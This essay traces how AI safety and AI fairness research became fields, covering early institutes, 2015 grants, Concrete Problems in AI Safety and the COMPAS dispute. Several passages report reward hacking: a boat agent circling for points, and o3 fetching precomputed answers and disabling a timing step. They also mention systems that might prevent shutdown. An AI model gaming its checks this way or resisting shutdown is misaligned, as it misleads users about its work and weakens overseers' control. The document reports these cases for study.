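# The growth of the AI safety research community since the early 2010s: funding, graduate training and collaboration between disciplines

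## What is the AI safety research community, and who belongs to it?

AI safety is research that aims to keep artificial intelligence systems, especially advanced ones, from causing serious harm. Alignment is the part of AI safety that tries to make a system pursue what its designers or users intend. AI safety researchers work in universities, non-profit institutes, government bodies and the companies that train the most capable models. In the early 2010s they were a few scattered groups, but they now have their own funders, training programmes and conferences. They share much of their subject with the AI ethics community, which studies the fairness, accountability and social effects of AI systems, mostly those already in use.

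The AI safety and AI ethics communities both took shape in the mid-2010s, as Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues recount in *Studying People to Study AI* (2026). AI safety began with alignment and drew on arguments by the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky about machines more capable than people. AI ethics developed from older research on algorithms in society and grew faster once systems in use did visible, documented harm. People in both communities still disagree about whether they form one field or two, and the answer affects how large the field looks, who counts as an expert in it and who can apply for its funding.

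### A risk score and a boat race

Most defendants booked into jail in Broward County, Florida, answer a questionnaire, and a commercial program called COMPAS turns the answers into scores from 1 to 10 for the risk that they will offend again. The county uses the scores mainly to decide whom to hold before trial. In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published a test of the program. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how its reporters obtained the scores of everyone assessed in 2013 and 2014, kept the pretrial cases, and compared the scores of 7,214 people with what they did over the next two years. The reporters counted any score of 5 or more as "higher risk".

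Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have been given a higher-risk score by the program (45% compared with 23%). Among those who did reoffend, 48% of white defendants had been given a low score, compared with 28% of Black defendants. Yet higher-risk scores proved right about as often for both groups, since 63% of the Black defendants and 59% of the white defendants who received one went on to reoffend.

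Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, disputed the analysis, according to Privacy International's *ProPublica analysis finds bias in COMPAS criminal justice risk scoring system*. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, later found a processing error that had raised the two-year reoffending rate in the data from 36.2% to 45.1%. The error also distorts the 63% and 59% figures, but it barely affects the gap in wrongful flags, the finding that made the case famous.

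The standard example from AI safety is an agent that the AI company OpenAI trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game, and described in *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (December 2016). OpenAI used reinforcement learning, in which an agent is rewarded with points and learns by trial and error how to collect more of them. CoastRunners gives points for hitting targets along the course but none directly for progress round it. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in circles and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20% more than human players.

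Researchers call this reward hacking, and it is no longer confined to toy settings. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, describes a task in which OpenAI's model o3 had to write fast code. Its code fetched the correct answer, which the scoring system had already worked out, and disabled a step needed to time it properly. The boat agent had no information about the purpose of a race, but when METR asked o3 whether such a plan fitted the user's intention, it answered "no" ten times out of ten. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the older safety organisations, reports many cases from 2026 that look deliberate.

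In *The Alignment Problem* (2020), Brian Christian treats biased résumé screening and possible threats to human existence as examples of the same problem, in which systems fail to do what people want or expect after people have tried to teach them. The two examples here fit together because both involve a substitute measure. OpenAI used the game's score in place of winning the race. Northpointe and ProPublica both used a new arrest in place of a new crime, but arrests depend on policing as well as on crime.

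Many people rejected the connection. In Wiblin and Harris's *#92* (2021), an episode of the podcast of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Christian recalled that about half the people he put the idea to agreed and half disagreed, though he thought opinion had since moved his way. In *The Alignment Problem* (2021), Bayesian Investor, a reviewer who worried about catastrophe, described starting the book wary of its interest in present-day systems, because most writers with that interest seemed to miss how bad things could get.

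The division between the AI ethics and AI safety communities has lasted. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, assembled 3,555 papers from the two communities and found that few engage seriously with the other side. Terms for racial disparity, facial recognition and ways to challenge an automated decision appear almost only in the ethics papers, while terms for catastrophic risk and hidden "backdoors" in models appear almost only in the safety papers. But both communities want to understand how models reach their outputs, distrust badly built benchmarks, and think that current governance falls short.

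### Effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk

Accounts of the AI safety community often use three terms from outside computer science. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good, and it supplied many of AI safety's early donors and recruits. Longtermism is the moral view that protecting the far future is among the most important things anyone can do today, because most of the people who will ever live may live then. An existential risk is a danger that could kill all of humanity or permanently ruin its prospects.

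Together, they give a reason to spend heavily on preventing a disaster that may be unlikely, since even a small cut in its probability matters a lot when the whole future is at stake. But someone who gives no special weight to the distant future still has reason to fear a disaster that would kill people now alive. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh list the belief that safety researchers are all committed longtermists among the caricatures that circulate when the two sides avoid each other.

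AI safety does have social ties to effective altruism, though. In the interview with Wiblin and Harris, Christian remarked that many people in the two communities are the same people, or friends. Critics cited by Bo and colleagues argue that these ties made people in the community think alike and shut out outsiders. According to the same account, the safety field has since broadened to include work on governance and on the wider systems in which people use AI.

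### What counts as AI safety?

In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) start from the view that a project belongs to AI safety if and only if it is "aimed at preventing or reducing harms from AI systems' development and deployment". They call this the Safety Conception. Under this definition, fixing the COMPAS error rates and stopping an agent from gaming its score are both AI safety projects.

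The definition is broad, but it excludes work on who may legitimately hold power over others through AI, on justice for people whom a system has already harmed, and on using AI to help people flourish, unless that work also aims to reduce harm.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini think many safety researchers would accept the definition if asked, but that the field does not act as though it were true. One tendency they describe is to use the term "AI safety" only for catastrophic risks. Their evidence includes an influential 2021 agenda for machine-learning safety that emphasizes "long-term and long-tail risks", and a 2024 paper by prominent researchers that describes the safety problem as a threat to human survival or control. A separate paper, *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025), calls the whole domain "survival-centric", although it counts immediate failures as part of the subject.

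The other tendency is to treat AI safety as a branch of safety engineering, the discipline that identifies hazards in engineered systems, estimates how likely they are and manages them. On the strict version of this view, only work that uses these methods counts as AI safety. That would exclude arguments about whether intelligent agents in general would have reasons to seek power, even though such arguments helped to start the field.

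Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue against both. They hold that a good concept of AI safety should explain why the field's typical projects belong together, and that using it should help to reduce harm.

On the first test, they point out that most technical safety work consists of experiments on existing models, and that the same methods apply whatever the size of the harm. A language model produces both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because both were in its training data. A definition tied to future catastrophe would separate these two problems even though they have the same cause.

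For the second test, they imagine three research communities. One ranks projects purely by how much harm they can be expected to prevent, another considers only catastrophic harm from future systems, and the third accepts only engineering methods. They argue that the first should prevent the most harm, because the other two discard good projects before weighing them. They also argue that the catastrophic definition can lead to gatekeeping. If two papers report nearly identical experiments on today's models, only the one that claims relevance to future systems counts as safety work, and mostly people who already believe in the catastrophic definition will make that claim. Companies could also profess concern about distant dangers while resisting effective regulation.

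They conclude from this that research on social harms and on catastrophic harms should appear at the same conferences, that AI companies should not keep separate "ethics" and "safety" teams, and that safety funders should consider work that never mentions catastrophe.

One worry is that work on catastrophe would lose out. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that it would lose only its automatic priority. If it prevents more harm, they argue, it will still earn priority on its merits, though they suspect it will not. Part of the disagreement is therefore about how likely and how bad a catastrophe would be, which no definition can settle.

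The narrow definition has a better defence than the one Harding and Kirk-Giannini answer. They stipulate that their first community ranks projects correctly, so it does best. Real reviewers have to guess, and as Harding and Kirk-Giannini say, work on existing systems is easier to assess. Reviewers can check a claim about a system in use far more easily than a claim about one that nobody has built. Research on unprecedented dangers could therefore lose in a common pool even when it deserves to win, and giving the field its own boundary protects that research.

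A defender of the narrow view can add that one problem is different in kind: how to supervise a system that is more capable than its supervisor and may resist correction. A larger bias audit does not solve that problem. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh favour joint work on shared problems, but they also allow that a full merger may be undesirable, since separate communities can follow independent lines of inquiry that a forced synthesis would dilute.

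These are good reasons for separate budgets and some separate institutions, but weaker reasons for a separate definition, because a funder can set money aside for catastrophic risk and still count research on biased risk scores as safety research. The broad definition seems the better guide to what a safety researcher should read, and the narrow one remains useful for counting the people who work on catastrophic risk.

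That choice changes the totals a good deal. Bo and colleagues surveyed 93 people who identified their own research as relevant to AI safety and ethics. Only 32 gave technical work as their main area. Another 26 studied AI together with its social setting, 25 worked on governance and 10 on moral and other normative questions. Someone who counts every self-identified researcher gets 93, and someone who counts only the technical ones gets about a third of that, from the same list of names. (The survey is no census: it recruited mainly from the attendees of one conference, and more than nine in ten respondents were in North America or Europe.)

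### What turns a topic into a field

A research field needs more than people who worry about a subject, even for decades. Its members need problems they recognise as shared, so that they can use each other's results. They also need venues where they can publish and judge each other's work, jobs that pay them to continue, degrees or other training that bring in newcomers, and funding that would continue if one enthusiast lost interest.

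Harding and Kirk-Giannini count any recognisably cohesive community of inquirers as a field, though they note that some readers would reserve the word "discipline" for subjects with their own university departments. They care about a field's boundaries because these affect what researchers read, whom they work with and whom politicians consult.

AI safety has no peer-reviewed conference exclusively its own, whereas AI ethics has two main ones, both founded in 2018: the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT, at first called FAT*) and the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES). Because much of the newest AI safety work appears as preprints and blog posts, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had to extend an earlier collection of the literature with papers from 35 laboratories and individual researchers. A newer body, the International Association for Safe and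 Ethical AI (IASEAI), holds an annual conference for both communities, where Bo and colleagues found most of their survey respondents. About 71% of those respondents worked in academia, and on average they had spent a little over four years in the area.

| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 2012 | The neural network AlexNet wins the ImageNet image-recognition contest and draws attention to deep learning |
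| 2014 | Nick Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence*, on the dangers of machines more capable than people |
| 2016 | ProPublica publishes its COMPAS analysis (May); Dario Amodei and colleagues publish *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, an early technical agenda; OpenAI describes the boat-race agent (December) |
| 2018 | FAccT (as FAT*) and AIES begin |
| 2020 | Christian publishes *The Alignment Problem* |
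| 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT (November) |
| 2024 | The new US AI Safety Institute publishes its statement of vision (May) |
| 2025 | Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker, becomes Coefficient Giving (November) |
| 2026 | IASEAI's annual conference brings together safety and ethics researchers from academia, industry, non-profits and government |

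## How did concern about advanced AI become a technical research field?

Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Eliezer Yudkowsky founded MIRI on 27 July 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, and they first meant to speed up the development of AI. The encyclopedia article *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* dates the institute's turn to the risks of AI to 2005. It worried that future systems might become superintelligent, meaning far more capable than people at almost everything. The institute took its present name in 2013, according to the EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. It contributed a statement of the problem, and claims to have been the first organisation to work on aligning such systems as a technical question. MIRI now thinks that its efforts failed, and it wants AI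 development to stop.

In 2005 Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford, which gave such worries a place in a university. According to *The misfit prodigy*, a profile of Bostrom, a small part of a gift from the technology writer James Martin paid for the institute. The gift, more than £70 million, was then the largest in Oxford's history. Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, a history by one of the institute's own researchers, puts Martin's initial funding and its extensions at £1.3 million between 2006 and 2012. In its early years FHI had three salaried researchers besides Bostrom, and AI was not their main subject. Their first large project, funded by the European Union, was on the ethics of human enhancement. Sandberg recalls that they sometimes took on less relevant research just to pay the bills.

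The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford began to focus on AI around 2010. Nick Bostrom had started a book on existential risk in 2009, and the chapter on AI outgrew the rest. FHI held its first conference on AI in January 2011, where an early draft of the book circulated. One of the speakers was Demis Hassabis of the newly founded DeepMind. FHI then hired two technical safety researchers, Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey. In 2012 Cambridge gained a sister institute, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, whose founding executive director, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, had been FHI's administrator.

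Many people who built AI systems doubted that concern about advanced AI had any scientific basis. Sandberg writes that FHI staff began to publish at AI conferences partly to answer that doubt. They also gained a respected ally in Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of the standard textbook on AI, who gave the keynote at a conference that FHI hosted in Oxford in September 2013. Russell could put the case to computer scientists as one of them, unlike Bostrom, a philosopher, or Yudkowsky, a writer without an academic post.

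### *Superintelligence* and the Puerto Rico conference

Bostrom's *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*, which began as a chapter of another book, came out in 2014. The danger readers most often took from it was that of a badly specified goal. People give a very capable system an objective that leaves out something they care about, and the system pursues it too effectively for them to step in.

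The book became a bestseller, and FHI's income rose substantially afterwards. Open Philanthropy alone gave £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018, and at its peak the institute had about 40 staff. Much of the second grant went unspent, because Oxford's philosophy faculty had little capacity to hire people and in 2020 froze hiring and fundraising altogether. FHI closed on 16 April 2024. (This is Sandberg's account, and he warns that it is not an unbiased one.)

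The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit run almost entirely by volunteers, brought the subject to a wider group of AI researchers at a three-day conference in Puerto Rico in January 2015. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and FLI, paid for the whole conference. FLI's *2015 Annual Report* (2016) counts 79 participants and names three main results: an open letter, a document setting out research priorities, and a $10 million donation from Elon Musk.

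The letter called for research on how to keep AI "robust and beneficial", and more than 8,600 people had signed it by the end of the year. *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015) lists among them the founders of DeepMind and research leaders from Facebook, IBM and Microsoft. Signatories did not have to believe that superintelligence was close or even likely. The letter still made the subject respectable, and Musk gave that as his reason for donating: "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important."

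### The grants of 2015

FLI set aside about $6 million of Musk's gift for a first call for proposals. About 300 researchers and groups applied, requesting a total of $105 million. On 1 July 2015 FLI announced 37 winners, about one in eight applicants.

The total is uncertain. The annual report gives $7.1 million, but the awards it lists add up to about $6.7 million, and a later page from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, gives $6.5 million. Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, contributed $1,186,000 because it judged that $6 million would leave good proposals without funding, though Fortune (2015) described the whole sum as Musk's. FLI had to spend Musk's money evenly over three years, which made one-year and two-year projects awkward to fund, so Open Philanthropy staff helped redesign some projects' budgets to fit.

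The awards covered law, economics and weapons policy as well as computer science:

| Lead investigator | Subject | Award |
|---|---|---|
| Nick Bostrom, Oxford | A research centre on AI strategy and policy, joint with Cambridge | $1,500,000 |
| Stuart Russell, Berkeley | Aligning a system's values with people's | $342,727 |
| Percy Liang, Stanford | Detecting failures so that systems behave predictably | $255,160 |
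| Benja Fallenstein, MIRI | Aligning superintelligent systems with human interests | $250,000 |
| Thomas Dietterich, Oregon State | Systems that notice when they face something unforeseen | $200,000 |
| Manuela Veloso, Carnegie Mellon | Systems that explain their decisions | $200,000 |
| Heather Roff, Denver | Human control of autonomous weapons | $136,918 |
| Peter Asaro, The New School | Legal liability for what autonomous systems do | $116,974 |
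| Michael Webb, Stanford | The economic transition to AI | $76,318 |
| Kaj Sotala, Theiss Research | Teaching human values through human-like concepts | $20,000 |

Some of the technical projects took opposite approaches. A Cambridge project concerned machines that rewrite their own programs. A cautious machine would accept a change only if it could prove that its new version would act safely. If the new version also acts on proofs, the old one has to trust the rules of proof that both use, since inconsistent rules can prove anything, including that a disastrous action is safe. But Gödel's second incompleteness theorem shows that no consistent, sufficiently strong proof system can prove its own consistency. The Cambridge team planned to build toy agents that used partial workarounds. IDSIA, a Swiss AI laboratory, thought such proofs depended on unrealistic assumptions. It received $196,650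 for its proposal to let a machine make small, reversible changes to itself and keep the ones that experience supported.

The money went both to people already in the field and to established researchers outside it. FHI researchers received about $1.8 million, more than a quarter of the itemised total. Most of this was for the joint centre, whose grant was the programme's largest, according to the University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research*. The outsiders included Dietterich, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, and Francesca Rossi, president of the main international AI conference. Open Philanthropy thought the review panel had favoured neither group, although some applicants worried about who sat on it.

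Open Philanthropy noticed that deep learning, the method behind most of the recent progress in AI, was somewhat under-represented among the winners. FLI had told finalists that requests below $100,000 stood a better chance, and some strong proposals from leading institutions dropped out between rounds. Open Philanthropy suspected that the small budgets had put people off, but it never asked those applicants why they had left.

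### A robot, a vase and five problems

Dario Amodei, a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, had helped review the first-round applications. A year later he was at Google Brain, Google's deep learning group, where he and five co-authors published "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", which machine learning researchers could use directly. Two of the co-authors, Paul Christiano and Jacob Steinhardt, had won FLI grants in 2015.

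Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, kept Bostrom's concern with badly specified goals but left out superintelligence. They argued that extreme scenarios are unnecessary for a useful discussion of the risks and can make it speculative and imprecise. They wrote instead about accidents, by which they meant unintended and harmful behaviour that comes from the poor design of a machine learning system. They sorted accidents by the point at which the design went wrong, starting with the objective function, the formula that scores how well a system is doing. A fictional robot that cleans an office illustrates all five problems:

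| Problem | What goes wrong | What the robot might do |
|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | The objective ignores things that the designer cares about | Knock over a vase because that lets it clean faster |
| Reward hacking | The objective has a loophole | Disable its own vision so that it finds no mess |
| Scalable oversight | Checking the true objective costs too much to do often | Throw away a lost phone along with the sweet wrappers, because it cannot ask about every item |
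| Safe exploration | The system does damage while it learns by trial and error | Try putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet |
| Distributional shift | Conditions in use differ from those in training | Apply habits from the office on a factory floor, where they are dangerous |

Side effects are one example of a worry that researchers turned into a technical problem. Suppose a robot earns reward only for moving a box across a room, and a vase stands in its path. Because the reward function gives the vase no value, the robot will break it if going through is even slightly quicker than going around. The designer could subtract points for breaking the vase, but the robot might also short out a socket or damage a wall, and nobody can list every such thing in advance.

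Amodei and colleagues therefore consider a general penalty for changing the environment. The penalty could grow with the distance, *d*(*sᵢ*, *s*₀), between the room's current state, *sᵢ*, and its starting state, *s*₀. The robot would then be penalized for breaking the vase, but also for any change that somebody else makes. If a person moves a chair, the robot has a reason to stop them or to put it back.

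A better penalty compares the room with how it would have looked if the robot had stood still. A chair that would have moved anyway no longer counts against the robot, but a vase the robot broke still does. Standing still is not always safe, though, for instance when the robot is carrying a heavy box. The designer could instead compare against some clumsy behaviour already known to be safe, and let the robot improve on that. Someone still has to decide how to measure how much two states of the room differ, because a room with a spinning fan stays the same on one measure and changes constantly on another.

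A different approach is to penalise the robot for being in a position to cause harm, such as carrying a bucket of water into a room full of electronics. One way to do this is to penalise empowerment, which measures how much information an agent's possible actions carry about what happens next. But a button that cuts the power to a million homes adds only one bit of empowerment, because the agent can either press it or not. A robot penalised for empowerment might also smash the vase now to remove the option of smashing it later.

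None of these proposals solves the problem, but a researcher can program each one and watch how it fails. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021), which calls *Concrete Problems* a landmark, describes one such test from AI Safety Gridworlds, a suite of small simulated worlds. An agent has to get from one place to another without making changes to its surroundings that it cannot undo. OpenAI's boat agent, which appeared six months after *Concrete Problems*, gave researchers a real case of reward hacking to study.

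"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" connected the new field to the older field of machine learning, where researchers had already written a good deal about safe exploration and distributional shift. That work now counted as AI safety. Much less had been written about side effects and reward hacking, so newcomers had room to contribute.

One drawback of the restatement was that its five problems did not include the possibility that a system might prevent people from shutting it down, which MIRI was studying with its FLI grant, although this comes up in the discussion of side effects. Some critics also thought the list too narrow because it traces each accident to a step in technical design. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) matches three of the problems with real systems to find aspects of the harm that frameworks like this one miss. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024)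 points to a later, broader list of unsolved problems that adds the monitoring of systems and the safety of the setting in which people use them.

### Berkeley, DeepMind and OpenAI

In 2016 Russell founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. Open Philanthropy gave $5,555,550 over five years to start it, about sixteen times what Russell had won from FLI the year before. The funder hoped that an academic centre would help establish AI safety as a field and make it easier for researchers to learn about the subject and work on it. The centre offered longer-term support than FLI's grants, which had paid for projects of one to three years, and gave doctoral students a place to work on safety in one of the world's best-known computer science departments.

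The first safety teams in companies are harder to date. The *Timeline of AI safety* records OpenAI's safety work accelerating in 2016, and *Concrete Problems* had authors at both OpenAI and Google Brain. Farquhar (2017), in *Changes in funding in the AI safety field*, put total funding for AI safety in 2016 at about $6.6 million, with the largest share going to MIRI. In the copy that AI Impacts (2017) republished, Farquhar reports that industry, especially DeepMind, spent more that year, but warns against assuming that research grew equally. Several key researchers had moved from MIRI, FLI and FHI to DeepMind and OpenAI, which paid higher salaries, so the same people cost more.

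These moves let safety researchers work beside the people building the most advanced systems and gave newcomers the prospect of a well-paid career in the subject. The moves also left non-profits and universities competing with companies for a very small number of experts.

### Why the field grew when it did

The possible explanations for why concern about advanced AI became a technical research field are better arguments, prestige, money and progress in deep learning. All four had an effect within a few years, so they are hard to separate, but the order of events helps somewhat.

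The case that arguments about AI risk drove the field's growth rests mostly on Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. An AI Impacts article dates the field's rapid growth from the book's publication. But the basic worry was much older. Yudkowsky had spoken at an FHI conference on global catastrophes in 2008, and for years afterwards only a handful of people had paid jobs in the field. Bostrom may have made the arguments easier to cite and to take seriously. But those arguments do not seem to have been what machine learning researchers needed, since the paper most directly aimed at them set superintelligence aside.

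There is more direct evidence for the role of prestige, because Musk said that the researchers' agreement had moved him to give. However, that account comes from FLI, which had organised the conference, the letter and the grants and had every reason to tell it that way. The agreement also depended on earlier funding, since Tallinn's money had paid to bring the researchers to Puerto Rico before their support attracted Musk's donation.

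Funding paid for work that would otherwise have been smaller or slower. Farquhar credits the FLI grants with setting off growth in smaller technical projects in 2016. Yet 300 applications within half a year suggest that many researchers already had ideas in this area, or could present their existing ideas as safety research. Open Philanthropy thought it fairly likely that some winners would have found funding elsewhere.

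Progress in deep learning best explains why the field emerged when it did. Amodei and colleagues give three reasons why accidents mattered more in 2016 than before: reinforcement learning was becoming more promising, agents and their environments were growing more complex, and people were giving AI systems more autonomy. A simple program in a simple setting has few ways to cause side effects or exploit flaws in its objective, which may be why so few people had studied these problems. The same progress also explains why companies wanted safety teams.

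Progress in deep learning does not explain where the questions came from. Better AI could have led only to more research on reliability by people already working on it. Instead, DeepMind and OpenAI hired from MIRI, FLI and FHI, and Berkeley's new centre was led by a researcher who had spoken at FHI's conference three years earlier. Deep learning probably created the demand for safety research, while the early institutes had people and problems ready. Funding then raised the field's prestige, which attracted more funding.

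The spread of machine learning would probably have led to research on its dangers even without the early AI safety institutes, but much less of that research would have been about losing control of advanced AI. *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* (Dean, Gilbert and colleagues, 2021) traces AI safety both to old fears of runaway machine intelligence and to the recent spread of machine learning. It also describes how research on fair machine learning took shape in roughly the same years, from work on data mining, legal arguments about discrimination and investigations such as ProPublica's. Fairness research developed without a book like *Superintelligence* or a donation from Musk.

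## How did research on fairness and accountability become a field?

Research on fair machine learning began with studies of software already in commercial use, and two of its best-known early papers concerned online advertising. Latanya Sweeney, a Harvard professor who studies data privacy, searched for her own name and saw an advertisement that began "Latanya Sweeney, Arrested?". It came from Instant Checkmate, which sells public records but had no arrest record for her. Searches for three women named Jill brought up neutral advertisements from the same company, although it had arrest records under all three names.

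*Discrimination in Online Ad Delivery* (Sweeney, 2013) tested whether searches for names typical of Black people brought up more advertisements suggesting an arrest than searches for names typical of white people. Sweeney took 63 first names, nearly all of which earlier studies had linked to Black or white babies, found real people who had them, and searched for 2,184 full names on two websites that carried Google's advertisements. On the site with more advertising, a name typical of Black people was 25% more likely to bring up such an advertisement. Some individual names differed much more. DeShawn, Darnell and Jermaine produced arrest advertisements in 81% to 86% of searches on one site, compared with 23% to 29% for Geoffrey, Jill and Emma. There were exceptions, such as Dustin, a mostly white name that brought up arrest advertisements at least as often as the Black names did.

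Sweeney showed the pattern but could not determine its cause. Instant Checkmate said it had given Google the same ad wording for groups of surnames, regardless of first name. If so, the difference arose in Google's system, perhaps because it had learned from what people clicked on, and it could have happened without anyone intending it. Sweeney wrote that studying the subject required combining sociology and computer science.

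Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, had already proposed a general definition of fair treatment. One of their examples was a tracking network that sorted web users into 66 groups, with names like "White Picket Fences", so that a bank could decide which credit card to show each visitor. Their rule is that people who are similar for the purpose of a decision should have similar chances of each outcome. In symbols,

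*D*(*M*(*x*), *M*(*y*)) ≤ *d*(*x*, *y*)

Here *d*(*x*, *y*) measures, from 0 to 1, how different two people are for the task at hand, *M*(*x*) is the set of probabilities the program gives person *x*, and *D* measures how far apart two such sets are. If two visitors are 0.05 apart, their chances of seeing the better card can differ by at most five percentage points. Two people who differ only in having a "Black" or a "white" first name would presumably be at distance zero, so Sweeney's advertisements would break the rule.

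The bank is free to choose the program that loses it the least money among those that obey the rule, and Dwork and colleagues showed that a computer can find this program efficiently. They thought it was not enough to require that a minority receive its proportional share of good offers, because a company could meet that requirement by making the offers to the wrong members of the minority, such as people it knew would have no use for them.

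The measure of similarity, *d*, is hard to choose. Dwork and colleagues called this one of the most challenging parts of their framework. They suggested that a regulator might impose the measure or a civil rights organisation might propose it, and that it should be public. A decade later, *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) still listed the problem among the rule's drawbacks, and added that the rule gives no guidance on people who are not alike. *Metric-Fair Prompting* (2025) applies the rule to medical question answering, but takes the measure as given. The mathematics is sound for any measure, so it leaves open the moral question of who counts as similar to whom, which computer scientists have no special authority to answer.

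### The Montreal workshop

Moritz Hardt, one of Dwork's co-authors, and Solon Barocas organised a one-day workshop on fairness, accountability and transparency in machine learning in Montreal on 12 December 2014. It was part of NIPS (now NeurIPS), one of the main machine learning conferences. NeurIPS's *Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning* presents the workshop as a response to a White House review of "big data" from earlier that year. The review had warned that automated decisions could discriminate unintentionally, and had called for more technical expertise to prevent this. The organisers wanted to know which formal definitions of fairness were meaningful, and whether there were practical ways to test if an existing program complied with a policy.

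In the mathbabe blog post *Fairness, accountability, and transparency in big data models* (2014), the mathematician Cathy O'Neil recalled that she knew of nobody else working on these questions when she left her job in 2011 to study them. In Montreal she found people from law, computer science and policy trading ideas. Michael Tschantz described how he and Anupam Datta had created fake web users who differed only in gender, and found that Google showed the male users far more advertisements for coaching towards jobs paying over $200,000. O'Neil enjoyed the argument over whether such a result was real, since the same experiment might come out differently an hour later. Ed Felten and Josh Kroll proposed encrypted records that would let an organisation prove it had applied the same rule to everybody, though not that the rule was fair. David Robinson and Harlan Yu reported on their work with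 civil rights groups in Washington.

### The COMPAS dispute

The workshop was a year and a half old when ProPublica published its test of COMPAS, the program that scores defendants in Broward County for their risk of reoffending. ProPublica printed the counts behind its result, and both sides of the dispute can be read from the same few numbers:

| | Higher-risk score, rearrested | Higher-risk score, not rearrested | Low score, rearrested | Low score, not rearrested |
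|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black defendants | 1,369 | 805 | 532 | 990 |
| White defendants | 505 | 349 | 461 | 1,139 |

ProPublica found that, among defendants who were not rearrested, 45% of Black defendants had received a higher-risk score, compared with 23% of white defendants. Using a statistical model that controlled for age, sex, previous offences and later rearrest, it still found Black defendants 45% more likely to receive a higher score.

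ProPublica took its method from a 2006 study that had attracted far less attention. In that study of 532 men in a work-release programme, a different risk score had wrongly rated 42.7% of the African Americans and 27.7% of the white men as high risk.

*Response to ProPublica*, by the vendor Northpointe, "unequivocally rejects" the finding of racial bias, and its subtitle names the two standards that the company thought its product met. "Predictive parity" means that a higher-risk score is right about equally often in each group, as it was here (63% for Black defendants and 59% for white defendants). "Accuracy equity" means that the score ranks people by risk about equally well in each group. ProPublica's own figures support the company on accuracy equity, since the score put two defendants in the right order of risk 62.5% of the time for white defendants and 62.3% for Black defendants.

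Northpointe also criticized ProPublica's statistics, saying that one analysis made the score look less accurate by including people whom the reporters had followed for less than two years. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* answered that this analysis used a technique designed to account for unequal follow-up periods. Three criminal justice researchers outside the company, Flores, Lowenkamp and Bechtel, published a rejoinder arguing that ProPublica had used faulty statistics and had failed to show any bias in COMPAS. Lowenkamp worked for the office that administers the federal courts and had recently co-written a study that cleared the courts' risk score of bias.

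### Why both sides could be right

Later in 2016 the computer scientists Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan and the economist Sendhil Mullainathan proved that no realistic score can meet both sides' demands at once. Other researchers independently reached similar results at about the same time.

A score is calibrated if, among people with the same score, the same proportion reoffend whichever group they belong to. Imagine a score with only two values. Of the people it rates high, 60% reoffend, and of those it rates low, 20% do, in both groups. The groups differ only in how many of their members get each rating:

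| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Rated high | 75 | 25 |
| Rated low | 25 | 75 |
| Reoffend | 45 + 5 = 50 | 15 + 15 = 30 |
| Do not reoffend | 30 + 20 = 50 | 10 + 60 = 70 |
| Wrongly rated high | 30 of 50 (60%) | 10 of 70 (14%) |
| Wrongly rated low | 5 of 50 (10%) | 15 of 30 (50%) |

A rating means the same thing in both groups, but a person who will not reoffend is four times as likely to get a high rating in group A as in group B. The opposite mistake, giving a low rating to someone who will reoffend, is five times as common in group B.

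Other numbers would not help. Let *p* be the proportion of a group who reoffend, its base rate. Let *x* be the average predicted risk of the people who do reoffend, and *y* the average predicted risk of those who do not. With a calibrated score, the average prediction for the whole group equals its base rate:

*px* + (1 − *p*)*y* = *p*

Error rates are equal here when *x* and *y* are the same in both groups. But if *p* differs between the groups, the equation can hold for both only when *x* = 1 and *y* = 0, meaning the score predicts every case perfectly. A calibrated score that predicts less than perfectly must therefore have unequal error rates.

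In ProPublica's data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants were rearrested. If COMPAS had flagged white reoffenders as often as Black ones, and its higher-risk scores had been right equally often for both groups, it would still have wrongly flagged about 27% of the white defendants who were not rearrested, compared with 45% of the Black defendants who were not. So most of the gap that ProPublica found would have remained in a score that met Northpointe's standard exactly.

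The proof does not show which standard to give up. The argument for calibration is that a score of 7 should mean the same risk whatever a person's race. Otherwise, a judge would have to adjust the score by race to interpret it. But calibration is a weak guarantee. A score based only on a person's neighbourhood could be calibrated and still be unfair to careful people in poor districts, because it leaves out everything that distinguishes them from their neighbours.

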